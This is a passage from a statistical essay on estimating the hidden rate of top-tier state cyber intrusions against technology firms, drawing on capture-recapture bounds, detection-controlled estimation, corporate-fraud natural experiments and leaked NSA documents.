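Security companies share information, so their discoveries are often not independent. Suppose that in 6 of the 18 campaigns found by only one company, that company had told another where to look, and the second had found the campaign too. There would then be 12 campaigns with one discoverer and 12 with two, and the floor would fall from 57 to 36. Shared leads make the floor less informative, but it remains a valid lower bound.

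The opposite problem is more serious. A first discovery can prevent a second one, because the victim removes the intruder or the attackers abandon their tools once the discovery is public. Another company may also keep quiet about a campaign that has already been reported. Each of these makes the count of campaigns with one discoverer too high, and the formula magnifies the error by squaring that count.

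Böhning, Kaskasamkul and van der Heijden (2018), in *A modification of Chao's lower bound estimator in the case of one-inflation*, show how large the resulting error can be. They simulated a population of 1,000, half of whom were recorded exactly once regardless of the usual process. Chao's formula estimated that 2,434 individuals were unrecorded, when the true number was 186.

Their replacement ignores the cases found once and uses those found twice and three times (f₃):

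estimated minimum missed = (2 ÷ 9) × f₂³ ÷ f₃²

In the simulation, this method gave the correct number, 186. If 4 of the 30 known campaigns had exactly three discoverers, it would give 3 missed campaigns and a floor of 33, compared with Chao's 57. Both approaches, in versions suited to a different distribution, were also applied to Dutch police records of domestic violence, where some offenders may stop after their first contact with the police. The estimated number of unrecorded offenders fell from 117,577 to 48,527.

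Mistakes in matching campaigns can also invalidate the bound. Security companies often use different names for the same group, so an analyst may not realise that two reports describe one campaign. If this happened to 2 of the 6 campaigns with two discoverers, the list would appear to have 32 campaigns, including 22 with one discoverer and 4 with two. The lower bound would then rise from 57 to more than 90. An analyst using Chao's bound should therefore check how each discoverer learned of each campaign and whether any campaign is listed twice.

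### Can a hidden rate be disproved?

None of these floors sets an upper limit on the number of top-tier compromises. For 1,000 firm-years with no known top-tier case, the upper limit is 60 compromises if the detection probability p is 5%, 300 if it is 1%, and 3,000 if it is 0.1%. A sceptic could fairly object that someone who believes the rate is high can always explain the lack of cases by assuming a lower p, so no evidence could ever count against the belief.

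The objection holds for the record of known intrusions. It applies equally to the opposite belief, since anyone who infers a low intrusion rate from an empty record is assuming that detection is likely, which the record cannot confirm. But other facts can rule out very high rates.

One such fact is that agencies have limited capacity. RAND expects even the most capable states to run only a handful of top-tier operations. Suppose, for illustration, that three states each start at most five such operations a year. That makes at most 150 in a decade against all targets worldwide. If no more than a fifth of them target the 100 technology firms, and each gets into one firm, there can be at most 30 top-tier compromises in 1,000 firm-years. This ceiling is the same whether p is 5% or 0.1%, so under these assumptions a claim of 300 compromises would be wrong however well the intruders hid.

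The ceiling's accuracy depends on the estimates used to calculate it. The leaked figure of 231 US operations in 2011 suggests a plausible scale for a whole country's activity, but it does not separate out the top tier. One operation against a shared supplier could compromise dozens of firms, which would raise the ceiling many times over. Automation may also let agencies run more operations with the same staff.

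Successful espionage can also be detected through its visible consequences, without relying on the victim's logs. A stolen design may appear in a competitor's product, or a government may reveal knowledge it could only have obtained by theft. If each top-tier compromise had a 10% chance of producing such a sign within the period, and nobody had seen one, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3 ÷ 0.10, or about 30 compromises.

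Such a ceiling works best for thefts that the thief must exploit in public. A state that ran a stolen AI model only on a secret network might never reveal the theft, and even if its public models suddenly improved, its own research could be the cause. The chance of a visible sign could then be far below 10%. The absence of consequences is also weak evidence about recent compromises, because exploiting stolen information takes time.

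A ceiling on the number of compromises also limits how low the detection probability can be. If there were at most 30 top-tier compromises in a decade and analysts confirmed 3 of them, defenders probably detect roughly 10% or more, allowing for chance. If the detection probability were 0.1%, three detections among 30 compromises would be very unlikely.

### The detection probability at which a decision changes

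A firm deciding whether to pay for better security may not need to know the top-tier rate exactly. It needs to know whether the rate is high enough to justify the cost. Suppose that a protection costs $5 million a year and would prevent half of all top-tier compromises, each of which would cost the firm $5 billion. The protection pays for itself if:

λ × 0.5 × $5 billion > $5 million

This is true when λ exceeds 0.002, or 2 compromises per 1,000 firm-years. The detection probability at which the decision changes is then:

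break-even p = known rate ÷ break-even λ

With 4 known top-tier cases in 20,000 firm-years, the known rate is 0.0002 per firm-year and the break-even p is 10%. If the firm thinks defenders detect fewer than one in ten top-tier compromises, it should buy the protection. Because there are only 4 known cases, the analyst should also show how much chance could affect the answer.

| Assumed p | Estimated compromises per 1,000 firm-years | 95% interval | Is the rate above 2? |
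|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.1 to 1.0 | No |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.2 to 1.7 | No |
| 10% | 2 | 0.5 to 5.1 | Unclear |
| 5% | 4 | 1.1 to 10 | Unclear |
| 2% | 10 | 2.7 to 26 | Yes |

The intervals lie entirely below 2 when p is above about 26%, and entirely above 2 when p is below about 2.7%. Between those values the firm might still buy the protection, but four cases are too few to show whether the rate exceeds the threshold. Misattribution would also change these values. If criminals were behind one of the four cases, the break-even p would fall from 10% to 7.5%.

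Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues recommend separating what the data show from what the analyst assumes in this way, then testing how the answer changes with the assumption. This makes disagreements easier to resolve. Two experts who put p at 15% and 40% disagree by a factor of almost three about the top-tier rate, but their best estimates both fall below the threshold. Experts who put p at 5% and 15% would make different decisions, so in that case better evidence about p would be worth gathering.

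The same calculation can show that a record is too short to be useful. If the firm has only 1,000 firm-years of data with no known top-tier case, the upper limit is 3 compromises even with perfect detection. The firm then could not rule out a rate of 2, whatever the value of p.

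## Models that make detection depend on skill

An analyst who can't estimate the detection probability for the top tier of attackers directly could try to predict it from the lower tiers, which have more known cases. This requires a model of how detection depends on the attacker's skill and the victim's monitoring. Economists and ecologists have used such models for decades, and their experience shows what the top-tier estimate would be based on.

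### The basic model

The model has one equation for how often compromises happen and another for how likely they are to become known. For attackers of tier k at firm i:

number of compromises ~ Poisson(λᵢₖ × tᵢ)

log λᵢₖ = aₖ + b × xᵢ

log(pᵢₖ ÷ (1 − pᵢₖ)) = c − d × sₖ + g × mᵢ

The sign ~ means "follows this distribution", and tᵢ is how many years of records the analyst has for the firm. In the equation for the compromise rate λ, aₖ sets the usual level for the tier, xᵢ describes what makes the firm a target (for example, whether it trains AI models), and b is how strongly xᵢ affects the rate.

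In the equation for the detection probability p, sₖ is the tier's skill and mᵢ is the quality of the firm's monitoring. The constant c sets the general level of detection, d is how much skill lowers it, and g is how much monitoring raises it. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of detection, a logistic form that keeps p between 0 and 1 whatever the values on the right.

As before, the number of known compromises follows a Poisson distribution if each becomes known independently. Leaving out the subscripts, the chance of exactly y known compromises is:

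P(y) = e^(−λpt) × (λpt)^y ÷ y!

The likelihood of the whole record is the product of these chances over all firms and tiers. The analyst chooses the values of a, b, c, d and g that maximize it. The counts still determine only the product of λ and p, so the analyst can separate λ from p only through the two equations, either because some variable appears in only one of them or because of the shape of the curves.

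### Inspectors who find different amounts

The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed models of this kind, known as detection-controlled estimation, to study rule-breaking. In *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, Feinstein (1989) used data from more than a thousand inspections by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He modelled violations as a Poisson process, allowed inspectors to miss some, and studied how much inspectors' detection rates varied. He also allowed violations to persist from one inspection to the next. An intrusion model needs the same feature, because an intruder the firm missed last year may still be there and should not be counted as a new compromise. *Detection Controlled Estimation* (Feinstein, 1990) is a later paper on the method.

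Differences between inspectors are useful because an inspector affects how many violations are found at a plant more than how many occur there. Suppose one inspector reports 6 violations per visit and another reports 3 at similar plants. The first presumably detects twice as large a share of the violations. But the shares could be 80% and 40%, in which case the plants average 7.5 violations, or 20% and 10%, in which case they average 30.

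*An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (Feinstein, 1991) applied the method to audits of 2,267 US tax returns from 1982 and 3,050 from 1985. In each year, 43 examiners had handled at least 15 of the cases, and the share of returns on which each found evasion ranged from 25% to over 90%. After adjusting for the taxpayers' characteristics, Feinstein estimated that examiners detected about half of all evaded income.

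For 1987, Feinstein's method put evasion by individuals who filed returns at about $66 billion. The tax authority used a different method, which relied mainly on re-examining returns with records that the original examiners didn't have, and its official figure was $67 billion. This agreement is the best evidence that detection-controlled estimation can estimate the total amount of evasion accurately.

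Less reassuringly, Feinstein's model estimated a somewhat lower detection rate for overstated deductions than for hidden income, even though overstated deductions leave a paper trail and should be easier to catch. He warned that the method estimates differences between examiners better than absolute levels. It finds the best examiners in the data, assigns them the highest detection rates, and measures everyone else against them. Estimates of how much evasion the best examiners caught ranged from about 75% to over 90%, depending on the version of the model. Feinstein suggested fixing the absolute level by giving some outstanding examiners a set of reference cases. That option isn't available for top-tier intrusions, because no defender is known to catch most of them.

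### A variable that changes detection alone

The inspectors satisfy what economists call an exclusion condition because they affect detection but not how often the event occurs. The analyst can therefore leave them out of the equation for λ.

In a separate invented example, firms have basic, standard or advanced monitoring, and monitoring doesn't affect how often ordinary state attackers get in. The known compromises per 1,000 firm-years are 3, 6 and 9 respectively, so advanced monitoring must detect three times as large a share as basic monitoring. Since no share can exceed 100%, we can conclude without any assumption about curves that the true rate is at least 9 per 1,000 firm-years.

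To get a single estimate, the analyst can assume that each step up in monitoring multiplies the odds of detection by the same factor, as in the logistic equation. The only solution is then a true rate of 12, with detection probabilities of 25%, 50% and 75%. Small changes in the data greatly change this estimate, as the next table shows for different known rates at firms with advanced monitoring.

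| Known rate, advanced monitoring | Estimated true rate | Estimated detection, basic monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | 33% |
| 9 | 12 | 25% |
| 10 | 18 | 17% |
| 11 | 36 | 8% |
| 12 | No finite estimate | Approaches zero |

With 1,000 firm-years at each level of monitoring, a count that averages 9 has a standard deviation of 3, so chance alone could produce any of these rows.

In the last row, the known rate doubles with each step. An exponential detection curve would fit that pattern equally well for any true rate of 12 or more. Feinstein warns, with a similar example, that if both occurrence and detection follow exponential curves, the analyst can estimate the effect of each variable but only the product of the average levels of occurrence and detection, not each level separately.

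Ecologists face the same problem when they count animals from a single visit to each site. *Estimates from non-replicated population surveys rely on critical assumptions* (2015) shows that with exponential curves for both abundance and detection, the data cannot determine the number of animals. Other curves allow an estimate, but simulations showed that it can vary widely and depend heavily on the curve. A response, *Revisiting resource selection probability functions and single-visit methods* (2015), agrees that the number is unidentifiable under certain detection models.

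This matters most for the top tier, because a logistic curve is almost exponential when detection is rare. Suppose there are 4 top-tier compromises per 1,000 firm-years, and the three levels of monitoring detect 5%, 9.5% and 17.4% of them. The rates of known compromises are then 0.20, 0.38 and 0.70 per 1,000 firm-years. A logistic curve with 40 compromises per 1,000 firm-years and about a tenth of the detection probability can give 0.20, 0.38 and 0.72. Even an analyst who knew the two lower rates exactly would need almost four million firm-years with advanced monitoring for the gap between 0.70 and 0.72 to reach twice its standard deviation.

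### Log retention and compulsory searches

For intrusions, how long a firm keeps its logs might satisfy the exclusion condition. Longer retention gives investigators more evidence, and attackers may not know or care how long a target keeps its logs. But firms that keep logs for years probably also spend more on keeping intruders out, which lowers their λ. Other firms may have extended retention because they were breached or expect to be, and those firms would be more likely victims. If firms with longer retention suffer more attacks, the analyst will mistake some of the extra compromises for better detection.

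Even if retention doesn't affect the compromise rate, it may barely affect whether top-tier intruders are detected. A team that deletes its traces, or works from devices the firm doesn't monitor, is not much easier to find in a two-year archive than in a 90-day one. The analyst could measure how retention affects the detection of criminals and assume the same effect for the top tier, but this assumption is least plausible for attackers who avoid logging.

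A compulsory search could work better if a government ordered a random selection of firms to look for intruders. The order would then be unrelated to earlier compromises, and if more cases were known at those firms than at the others, the difference would come from better detection. In practice, a government would be more likely to order a search after a warning, and to choose firms it believed were compromised. Searchers might also look only for files and addresses from earlier cases, in which case intruders who use new ones for every victim, like the BRICKSTORM groups, would escape again. An intruder who read about the order could also leave before the search began.

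Known top-tier cases are also rare. If a search doubled the top tier's detection probability from 5% to 10%, the expected number of known cases in 1,000 firm-years would rise from 0.2 to 0.4. The analyst would need about 60,000 firm-years with a search, and as many without one, before that difference was twice its standard deviation.

Stoner and colleagues, studying under-reported disease, simulated data and replaced the variable that governed reporting with progressively weaker substitutes. The estimates became less accurate, but including even a substitute could be better than leaving the variable out, without necessarily introducing bias. This depends on the substitute being related to reporting, which the analyst has to know from other evidence.

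### Opposite models with the same fit

Without an exclusion condition, the basic model cannot show even whether skill lowers detection. The model multiplies an exponential function by a logistic one. Papadopoulos and Santos Silva (2012), in *Identification issues in some double-index models for non-negative data*, show that if the same variables appear in both equations, every model of this kind has a mirror image with exactly the same fit. The mirror image replaces p with 1 − p and multiplies λ by p ÷ (1 − p).

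For the example of 1,000 firm-years, the results are:

| Tier | True compromises | True detection | Mirror compromises | Mirror detection | Known in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | 40 | 60% | 60 | 40% | 24 |
| Ordinary state | 10 | 30% | 4.3 | 70% | 3 |
| Top tier | 4 | 5% | 0.21 | 95% | 0.2 |

In the mirror model, top-tier intruders are very rare and defenders catch nearly all of them. A computer searching for the best fit could end up with either model, depending on the starting values.

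An analyst can rule out the mirror by assuming that skill lowers detection. Other evidence makes this assumption reasonable, but the fitted model then provides no further support for it. The assumption also leaves many other possibilities, because when each tier has its own base rate, a change in λ can offset almost any change in detection.

### Fraud that nobody has discovered

Researchers who study corporate fraud know which firms regulators have caught, but they cannot confirm that any other firm is honest. Wang (2013) dealt with this by adapting a two-equation model that Poirier had published in 1980. Hahn, Murray and Manolopoulou (2014), in *A Bayesian partial identification approach to inferring the prevalence of accounting misconduct*, set it out. Each firm has one score for fraud and another for detection:

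fraud score = effect of the firm's characteristics + u

detection score = effect of the firm's characteristics + v

The terms u and v represent everything the researcher has not measured. They are normally distributed and may be correlated. A firm commits fraud if its fraud score is above zero, and the fraud enters the record only if the detection score is also above zero. These are called partial-observability models because the researcher sees only whether fraud and detection both occurred. Poirier had shown that an analyst can estimate both equations and the correlation if certain variables appear in one equation but not the other.

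Hahn and colleagues tested Wang's model on 2,000 simulated cases. When the data came from that model, it estimated each firm's chance of fraud more accurately than their own, more cautious method did. But when the true scores rose and fell in waves while Wang's model used straight lines, its estimates were badly wrong. Their method did much better on those data, but they had given it the correct detection probabilities, and they acknowledge that incorrect ones could have made its estimates badly wrong too.

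They then studied 25,889 firm-years of US company data from 2004 to 2010. The Securities and Exchange Commission had taken published enforcement action over accounting in only 0.5% of these. The researchers chose the detection equation instead of estimating it. They assumed, for example, that the firm with the most press coverage was about six times as likely to be caught as a firm with none, and that the average chance of detection was 30%. On these assumptions, no more than 15% of firms engaged in misconduct.

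In one version of Hahn and colleagues' analysis, firms with a lot of cash appeared less likely to commit fraud, and firms with high incomes more likely. Both patterns reversed when the researchers assumed that cash makes misconduct harder to discover and that high income attracts scrutiny. An intrusion analyst could make a similar mistake about rich technology firms. If these firms have more known compromises than others, attackers may prefer them, or their security teams may be better at detecting intrusions.

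The estimated overall amount of fraud depended mostly on the assumed average detection rate and on an assumed maximum for any one firm's chance of fraud. Hahn and colleagues say so explicitly, which seems a better use of such a model than presenting its output as a measurement. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) instead measures detection with a natural experiment.

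### Predicting the top tier from the lower tiers

The example of 1,000 firm-years is a simple test of extrapolation because the true detection probability for its top tier is known to be 5%. Suppose an analyst has reliable outside evidence that defenders detect 60% of criminal compromises and 30% of ordinary state ones. The analyst assigns the three tiers skill levels of 1, 2 and 3, draws a curve through the two known points, and extends it to the top tier.

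When the probability of detection falls from 60% to 30%, the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.43, a factor of 3.5. On a logistic scale, another fall by that factor gives odds of 0.12, or a probability of about 11%. On a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to an exponential curve, the probability halves again to 15%. Dividing the 0.2 expected known cases by each final probability gives the number of top-tier compromises.

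| Curve | Predicted top-tier detection | Estimated compromises |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0% | No finite estimate |
| Probit (based on the normal distribution) | 9.6% | 2.1 |
| Logistic | 10.9% | 1.8 |
| Exponential | 15% | 1.3 |
| True values | 5% | 4 |

All four curves pass exactly through 60% and 30%, so data from the lower tiers can't be used to choose between them. The usual curves give 1.8 and 1.3, which are less than half the true number of 4 but much closer to it than the raw figure of 0.2.

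Ordinary margins of error would not reveal the problem. If each of the lower tiers' detection probabilities could be wrong by three percentage points, the logistic prediction would range from about 7% to 15%, and the estimated number of compromises from 2.7 down to 1.3. The true number lies outside that range because the error comes from assuming a logistic curve.

The spacing of the tiers matters as much as the curve. Numbering them 1, 2 and 3 assumes that the step from criminals to ordinary state operations is the same size as the step from there to the top tier. RAND's staffing figures support this if the criminals are mostly OC3 groups, since staff numbers rise from 10 to 100 to 1,000. But budgets rise from $1 million to $10 million to $1 billion, so the last step is twice as large if each tenfold increase counts equally. With the tiers spaced by budget, the logistic curve gives a detection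 probability of 3.4% and an estimate of 5.9 compromises, and the exponential curve gives 7.5% and 2.7. The same record and the same two detection probabilities can therefore support estimates from 1.3 to 5.9 compromises, even without considering less common curves.

Fitting any smooth curve also assumes that nothing changes abruptly between OC4 and OC5. A team with access that its agency developed over decades might bypass the monitoring that catches everyone else, and the detection rate would then drop suddenly. If intelligence services concentrate on the best foreign teams, the rate might instead level off or rise. Data on criminals cannot be used to test either possibility.

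### Skill as a hidden variable

Tier labels are often missing or wrong, so an analyst might instead treat skill as a hidden variable that differs between attackers. In such a model, greater skill raises the chance that an attempt succeeds and lowers the monthly chance that defenders discover the intruder afterwards.

A link between success and discovery can greatly distort estimates of the number of compromises. Suppose there are 100 crude attempts, of which 10% succeed, and 100 skilled attempts, of which 40% succeed. Defenders discover 60% of the successful crude intruders and 5% of the successful skilled ones. There are then 50 compromises, 10 crude and 40 skilled, of which defenders discover 6 crude and 2 skilled. The average detection probability over all 200 attempts is 32.5%. An analyst who divided the 8 known compromises by that average would estimate about 25 compromises, half the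 true number, because skilled intruders, who are rarely discovered, make up a larger share of compromises than of attempts.

In one version of his tax model, Feinstein allowed unmeasured influences on evasion and detection to be correlated. The estimated correlation was 0.8, so people with a greater tendency to evade were more likely to be caught. He suggested that examiners notice something suspicious about these taxpayers and look harder. Allowing for the correlation also made the examiners' estimated detection rates more alike, ranging from 40% to 70%. Skilled intruders should produce a negative correlation, so an analyst should not assume that the correlation is positive, as in the tax data, or zero.

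Discovery dates alone are not enough to estimate hidden skill. Suppose defenders have a 20% chance each month of discovering any given intruder in one half of the group, and a 2% chance for any given intruder in the other half. The average chance falls from 11% in the first month to about 3% a year later, because most of the remaining intruders are the stealthy ones. The average could fall in exactly the same way if all intruders were equally skilled but their traces faded with time.

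To separate these explanations, the analyst needs to see the same attacker more than once. If one group's intrusions repeatedly last longer than another's, the difference is more likely to come from the group than from fading traces. This comparison requires correct attribution, and the stealthiest groups are unlikely to have several known intrusions. The analyst also needs records of failed attempts, because successful intrusions appear in the data only if somebody discovers them. Firms do log many blocked attacks, but it is hard to tell who was behind them, and a skilled team's failed attempts may also go unnoticed.

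### Cases that never come to light

A cure model divides intrusions into those that somebody will eventually discover and those that nobody ever will. As before, q is the share that will eventually come to light and G(a) is the share of those discoveries made within a months. If both can depend on skill, s:

chance of discovery within a months = q(s) × G(a, s)

Unlike a simple delay model, this can describe the top tier in the running example, whose discovered intrusions have ordinary delays.

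In medicine, researchers can estimate the cured share because they have a list of all the patients. If relapses become rare after several years, so that the survival curve flattens, the patients still well at that point are probably cured. An intrusion analyst would need a list of compromises that included the undiscovered ones, with some measure of each attacker's skill, and would have to follow them long enough.

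Even a complete list of compromises might leave q, the share that is eventually discovered, uncertain. Suppose a leak revealed 100 compromises to an analyst but not to the victims, who discovered 60 of them within three years. If the other 40 are never discovered, q is 60%. If each has a 5% chance of discovery per year, q is 100%, but the last discoveries could take decades, and there is a 13% chance of none in the fourth year. Researchers recognised fast16 after about 21 years, so a lack of new discoveries after three years is weak evidence that the rest will stay hidden.

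This uncertainty does not matter for estimating the compromise rate. The detection probability after three years is 60% in both cases, and the analyst uses that number to correct the estimate at that date. The difference does matter for predicting how many old intrusions will be detected later.

### Judging skill by the length of stay

All of these models need a measure of skill that doesn't depend on how long the intruder stayed hidden. If top espionage groups are defined by their years of undiscovered theft, for example, it is circular to argue that skilled groups are harder to detect.

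Suppose that all intruders are equally skilled, and that each month 20% of the intrusions that can still be discovered are either discovered or lose their last traces. Those that are discovered take 5 months on average. About 7% of them take more than a year, and an analyst might label the intruders behind these as top-tier. Their intrusions would have an average delay of 17 months, compared with about 4 for the others, so skill would seem to have a large effect even though all the intruders are equally skilled.

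The label would also be applied to the wrong cases. In the running example, discovered intrusions have the same distribution of delays in all three tiers. Of the 27.2 known compromises expected in 1,000 firm-years, about 1.9 would take more than a year to be discovered, and the expected number of top-tier compromises among them is only 0.014. An analyst who divided 1.9 by 5% would estimate 37 top-tier compromises instead of 4.

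The same mistake can be harder to see in a hidden-skill model. If the model estimates skill mainly from discovery dates, its estimates largely restate how long each intruder stayed, so the analyst cannot use them as separate evidence that skill delays discovery.

Better measures of skill use features that were fixed before anyone found the intruder, such as whether the attackers used an unknown software flaw or built new tools for the target. But top-tier teams sometimes use simple methods too, and analysts see these features only in discovered cases, so the features are more useful for describing known intruders than for counting undetected ones.

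### Attempts with cybersecurity data

Some researchers have estimated hidden incidents, but mostly of kinds that victims already know about. *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) used capture-recapture with three sources, including police reports, to estimate how many Dutch businesses suffered ransomware attacks from 2019 to 2023 and what share of the attacks were reported. Victims usually know when ransomware has hit them, so the missing cases are mainly ones they kept quiet. *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip* (Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten, 2017) also concerns disclosure, since it investigated unreported data breach notifications. Bell, Günster and Kozbur (2026) originally titled their paper *Estimating Dark Figures: An Application to Cybercrime*, where a "dark figure" is the number of crimes missing from the record.

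*Statistical Models for the Number of Successful Cyber Intrusions* (Leslie, Harang and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to the basic model's equation for λ. Its model predicts the number of intrusions at each of 41 organisations that used the same security provider, based on the organisation's internet traffic, size and other characteristics. An intrusion counted only if the provider's analysts had detected and confirmed malicious software, so the model predicts only known intrusions. Leslie and colleagues note that if a less capable defender had previously protected an organisation, its past count could be far below the true number.

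They found that organisations with more violations of network security policy also had more intrusions, while the number of computers made no significant difference. Careless users may well let more intruders in. The provider may also have recorded more violations and more intrusions wherever it watched most closely, because a violation entered the data when the provider wrote a report about it. A detection equation could separate these explanations if the provider had changed its monitoring for reasons unrelated to its clients' risk, for instance by installing new sensors at client sites in random order.

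## Measuring detection from outside the detected record

A model of detection needs at least one number that the known intrusions cannot supply, so somebody has to measure how often defenders notice. This takes a validation sample, meaning a set of compromises known by a route that did not depend on the victim's detection. If an analyst has n such compromises, and defenders had already discovered k of them, the estimate is:

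p ≈ k ÷ n

The health workers who traced lost patients in Zambia created a sample of this kind. For intrusions, an analyst could search some firms much harder than usual, obtain the attackers' own records, or arrange for a friendly team to break in.

### Arthur Andersen's former clients

The best example of a harder search comes from corporate fraud. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large US public companies when one of its clients, Enron, collapsed in a fraud scandal in late 2001. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to check the old accounts. Journalists, investors and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) also searched these companies for fraud. Dyck and colleagues used this sudden scrutiny to estimate what share of corporate fraud is normally detected.

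The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. It counted only misconduct that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Because this misconduct was already under way, the scrutiny could not have deterred it.

If F is the rate of fraud in both groups:

frauds found per former Andersen client = F × p under scrutiny

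frauds found per other company = F × p in normal times

Dividing the second line by the first cancels F, which is impossible with a count of known cases from only one group. If the scrutiny exposed every fraud, p under scrutiny is 100%, and the ratio equals the detection probability in normal times.

| Type of misconduct | Cases found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud exposed by auditors | 21 | 0.29 |
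| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 0.34 |
| Securities fraud lawsuits | 63 | 0.47 |
| Enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission | 59 | 0.52 |

For corrected accounts, these figures imply about 51 cases among the former Andersen clients (14%) and 117 among the other companies (5%). Dyck and colleagues combine the first two rows for their best estimate of the detection probability, because new auditors were most likely to find those kinds of misconduct. The estimate is 0.33, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 0.45. They conclude that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

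The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies before the scandal. Andersen's own conviction is weak evidence against this assumption, because it was for obstructing justice rather than for bad audits, and it was unanimously overturned on appeal. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures of fraud from 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. Some of these measures were warning scores calculated from every company's published accounts, so they did not depend on anyone catching the fraud.

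Dyck and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded. The ratios were 0.98 for enforcement cases, 1.12 for corrected accounts and 0.63 for lawsuits, and none differed significantly from 1. If the scrutiny had only exposed frauds sooner, the former Andersen clients should have had fewer discoveries than other companies in the later period. The similar rates suggest that the scrutiny exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

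### Why one-third is an upper bound

The scrutiny probably did not expose everything. If it exposed a share c of the frauds at former Andersen clients, the detection probability in normal times is:

p in normal times = ratio × c

With c at 60%, for example, the estimate falls from 33% to 20%. Two facts suggest that c was below 100%. About a quarter of Andersen's clients kept the same partner at their new audit firm, and that partner might have been reluctant to expose old mistakes. New auditors also had no role in uncovering some offences, such as price fixing, that can lead to securities lawsuits.

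Other companies probably also received more scrutiny than usual after Enron, which would raise the number of frauds found in the comparison group and therefore the ratio. Both problems make detection look more likely than it normally is, so 0.33 is best read as an upper bound, setting aside the uncertainty expressed by its interval.

Dyck speculated that a similar share of fraud goes undetected in Canada, according to the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*. Extending the estimate to intrusions would be much more speculative. A company has to keep accounts, which a new auditor can examine years later, but an intruder's traces may be gone within months, so the study's method is more useful here than its estimate.

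### A similar search for intruders

Suppose researchers expose a campaign that entered firms through one popular remote-access product. Every firm that uses the product searches its network thoroughly, while other firms carry on as before. When comparing the two groups, the analyst should count only unrelated intruders who were already inside. Including the exposed campaign would bias the comparison, because the product's users were more likely to be its victims.

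A thorough search can find several intruders at once. In March 2014, Kaspersky found tools from six groups on one machine at a research institute in the Middle East, according to The Intercept's *Leaked Files Show How the NSA Tracks Other Countries’ Hackers* (2018). But as with a compulsory search, this works only if the searchers look for more than the files and addresses linked to the exposed campaign.

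A closer parallel to Andersen would be a security company that suddenly lost its reputation, so that all its clients hired new investigators. The analyst would still have to assume that these clients had been compromised as often as other firms. That assumption is less plausible than it was for Andersen's clients, because a poor security company may let in more intruders as well as fail to detect them afterwards.

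Even a good comparison could be misleading about the top tier. Suppose a thorough search raises the detection probabilities in the running example as follows.

| Tier | Normal detection | Detection in a thorough search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | 60% | 90% | 67% |
| Ordinary state | 30% | 60% | 50% |
| Top tier | 5% | 10% | 50% |

The analyst sees only the last column, where top-tier intruders look as easy to catch as ordinary state ones. The 50% figure is a valid upper bound for both, but it is ten times the true value for the top tier, so dividing the 0.2 known cases by it gives 0.4 compromises instead of 4. Intruders who left cleanly before the search are missing from both groups, so they don't affect the ratio.

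A natural experiment of this kind is therefore most useful for studying criminals and ordinary state operations, where a good search might find most of the intruders. For the top tier, the analyst would need to know how many intruders the search missed, which is the original problem again. The analyst would also have far fewer cases than the 168 corrected accounts in the fraud study.

### The 231 operations

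An attacker's own records could avoid this problem, because they include the victims who never noticed. The ideal record would name each victim and the date of entry. An analyst could then find out how many victims already knew about the intrusion when the record leaked. Discoveries after the leak should not count, since victims may have learned from it where to look.

The best-known figure from the attacker's side is much less detailed. *U.S. spy agencies mounted 231 offensive cyber-operations in 2011, documents show* (Gellman and Nakashima, 2013) takes its count from a secret intelligence budget leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Nearly three-quarters of the operations were against top-priority targets, but the document gave few other details. Without names or dates, nobody can say how many of the operations were publicly known before the leak.

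The 231 operations also appear to exclude most espionage. US agencies define offensive operations as those meant to manipulate, disrupt or destroy information or computers. They call secret access for copying information "exploitation", which would include stealing model weights. The total is therefore a poor guide to how often a state steals information.

The same budget describes an exploitation programme code-named GENIE. In 2011 it had implants (hidden programs that give an operator access) on 68,975 machines and made full use of 8,448 of them. These figures count machines rather than organisations, so they do not give the number of victims either. GENIE spent $652 million in fiscal 2013, less than RAND's upper limit for a single OC5 operation, so very few of its implants can have belonged to operations on that scale.

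The budget does provide better evidence about hiding. In it, an agency describes changing a target's logs to conceal an intrusion as a normal part of its own work. Most other evidence that skilled intruders remove their traces comes from intruders who were caught, and those may be the less careful ones.

### The NSA's list of other attackers

When NSA operators broke into a foreign computer, they wanted to know whether another state's hackers were already there, because those hackers might steal the NSA's tools or attract attention. A team called Territorial Dispute wrote software to check. The Shadow Brokers leaked the software in 2017, and researchers led by Boldizsár Bencsáth at the CrySyS Lab, a Hungarian university laboratory, tried to work out which hackers it was designed to detect.

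The software contained 45 numbered signatures, each made up of a few telltale signs of one operation or group. The Intercept reported that the researchers could firmly identify only a handful, although they had plausible guesses about many others. SecurityWeek's *NSA Used Simple Tools to Detect Other State Actors on Hacked Devices* listed ten matches with groups or tools that security companies had already studied, including Stuxnet, Turla, APT28 and Dark Hotel. Some signatures matched no known group.

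At least one of the ten matches was wrong. The researchers had linked signature 37 to a known group, Iron Tiger, because of a misleading file on VirusTotal. Sophos' *Shadow Broker leaked NSA files point to unknown APT group* reports that the security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade later traced the signature to a group not publicly known before, which he named Nazar. Kaspersky linked signature 27 to another group, DarkUniverse, after the leak, according to OODA Loop.

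These results give only a very rough range for the share of the 45 entries that were publicly known before the leak. If the other nine matches are right and each has its own signature, at least 9 were known, or 20%. If signatures 27 and 37 were the only unknown ones, 43 were known, or 96%. The true share could be anywhere in between, or below 20% if some of the nine matches are wrong guesses.

The share also depends on when the list is compared with public knowledge. The Shadow Brokers probably took the files in 2013, four years before publishing them. The NSA seems to have been tracking some of Dark Hotel's tools in 2011, about three years before security companies exposed the group. Someone making the comparison in 2013 would therefore have counted Dark Hotel as unknown.

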